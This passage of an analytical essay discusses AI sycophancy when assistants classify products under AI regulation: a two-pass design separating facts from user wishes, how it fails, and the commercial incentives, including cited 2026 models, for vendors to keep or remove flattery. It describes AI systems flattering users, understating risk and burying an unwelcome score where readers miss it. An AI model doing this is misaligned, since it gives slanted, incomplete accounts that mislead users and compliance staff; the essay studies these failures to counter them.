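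The main limitation is that the user's wish also shapes how they describe the facts. If the head of product calls the tool "a searchable list that helps recruiters prepare", that description is still slanted after "make it not high-risk" is removed from the request. The first pass should check the facts too, but it can't discover that the tool ranks candidates if the company has hidden this from every document.

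Separating facts from wishes can also fail. A filter might remove "we hope to be exempt because the software no longer ranks anyone" and lose the most important fact. A determined user could keep changing the description until the first pass gives the class they want, unless the system keeps earlier descriptions and questions the changes.

The second pass still has access to the user's wish to understate the risk, so it might put the score deep in the document, where readers could miss it. The last check therefore has to cover emphasis as well as facts, except in a brief labelled as advocacy.

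### Who will pay for candor

Developers have commercial reasons to keep some sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. The shopping study is more encouraging, because the chatbot's honesty reduced customers' immediate satisfaction by almost nothing. But if customers rarely learn the outcome, developers would gain little from the chatbot being right.

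Removing rewards for agreement might not be enough. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model in which a company wants its AI to look reliable and users are more likely to check surprising answers. Answers close to the user's own view get less scrutiny, which can make sycophancy profitable even if nobody rewards agreement. For example, a head of product might send a "high-risk" answer to a lawyer but file a "not high-risk" one unread. If users check every answer equally, the AI in this model exaggerates instead. The incentive to flatter weakens as the AI's real precision approaches what the company advertises, so a vendor that makes modest claims has less reason to flatter.

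Companies that face fines have a reason to pay for candid advice. If a small provider has a 2% chance of the €600,000 maximum fine, avoiding that risk is worth €12,000. If the chance is 0.1%, avoiding it is worth only €600, and the company may prefer an assistant that writes what the company wants. Candid advice has some value even without enforcement, because it can save the maker of the CV converter from paying for high-risk duties it doesn't have.

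The person who chooses the assistant may not be the one who faces these consequences. A head of product with a launch date may prefer the agreeable assistant, but the compliance department has to deal with the authority later. Vendors can therefore sell candor more easily to the compliance department, which could ask them for matched test results on products like its own before it buys.
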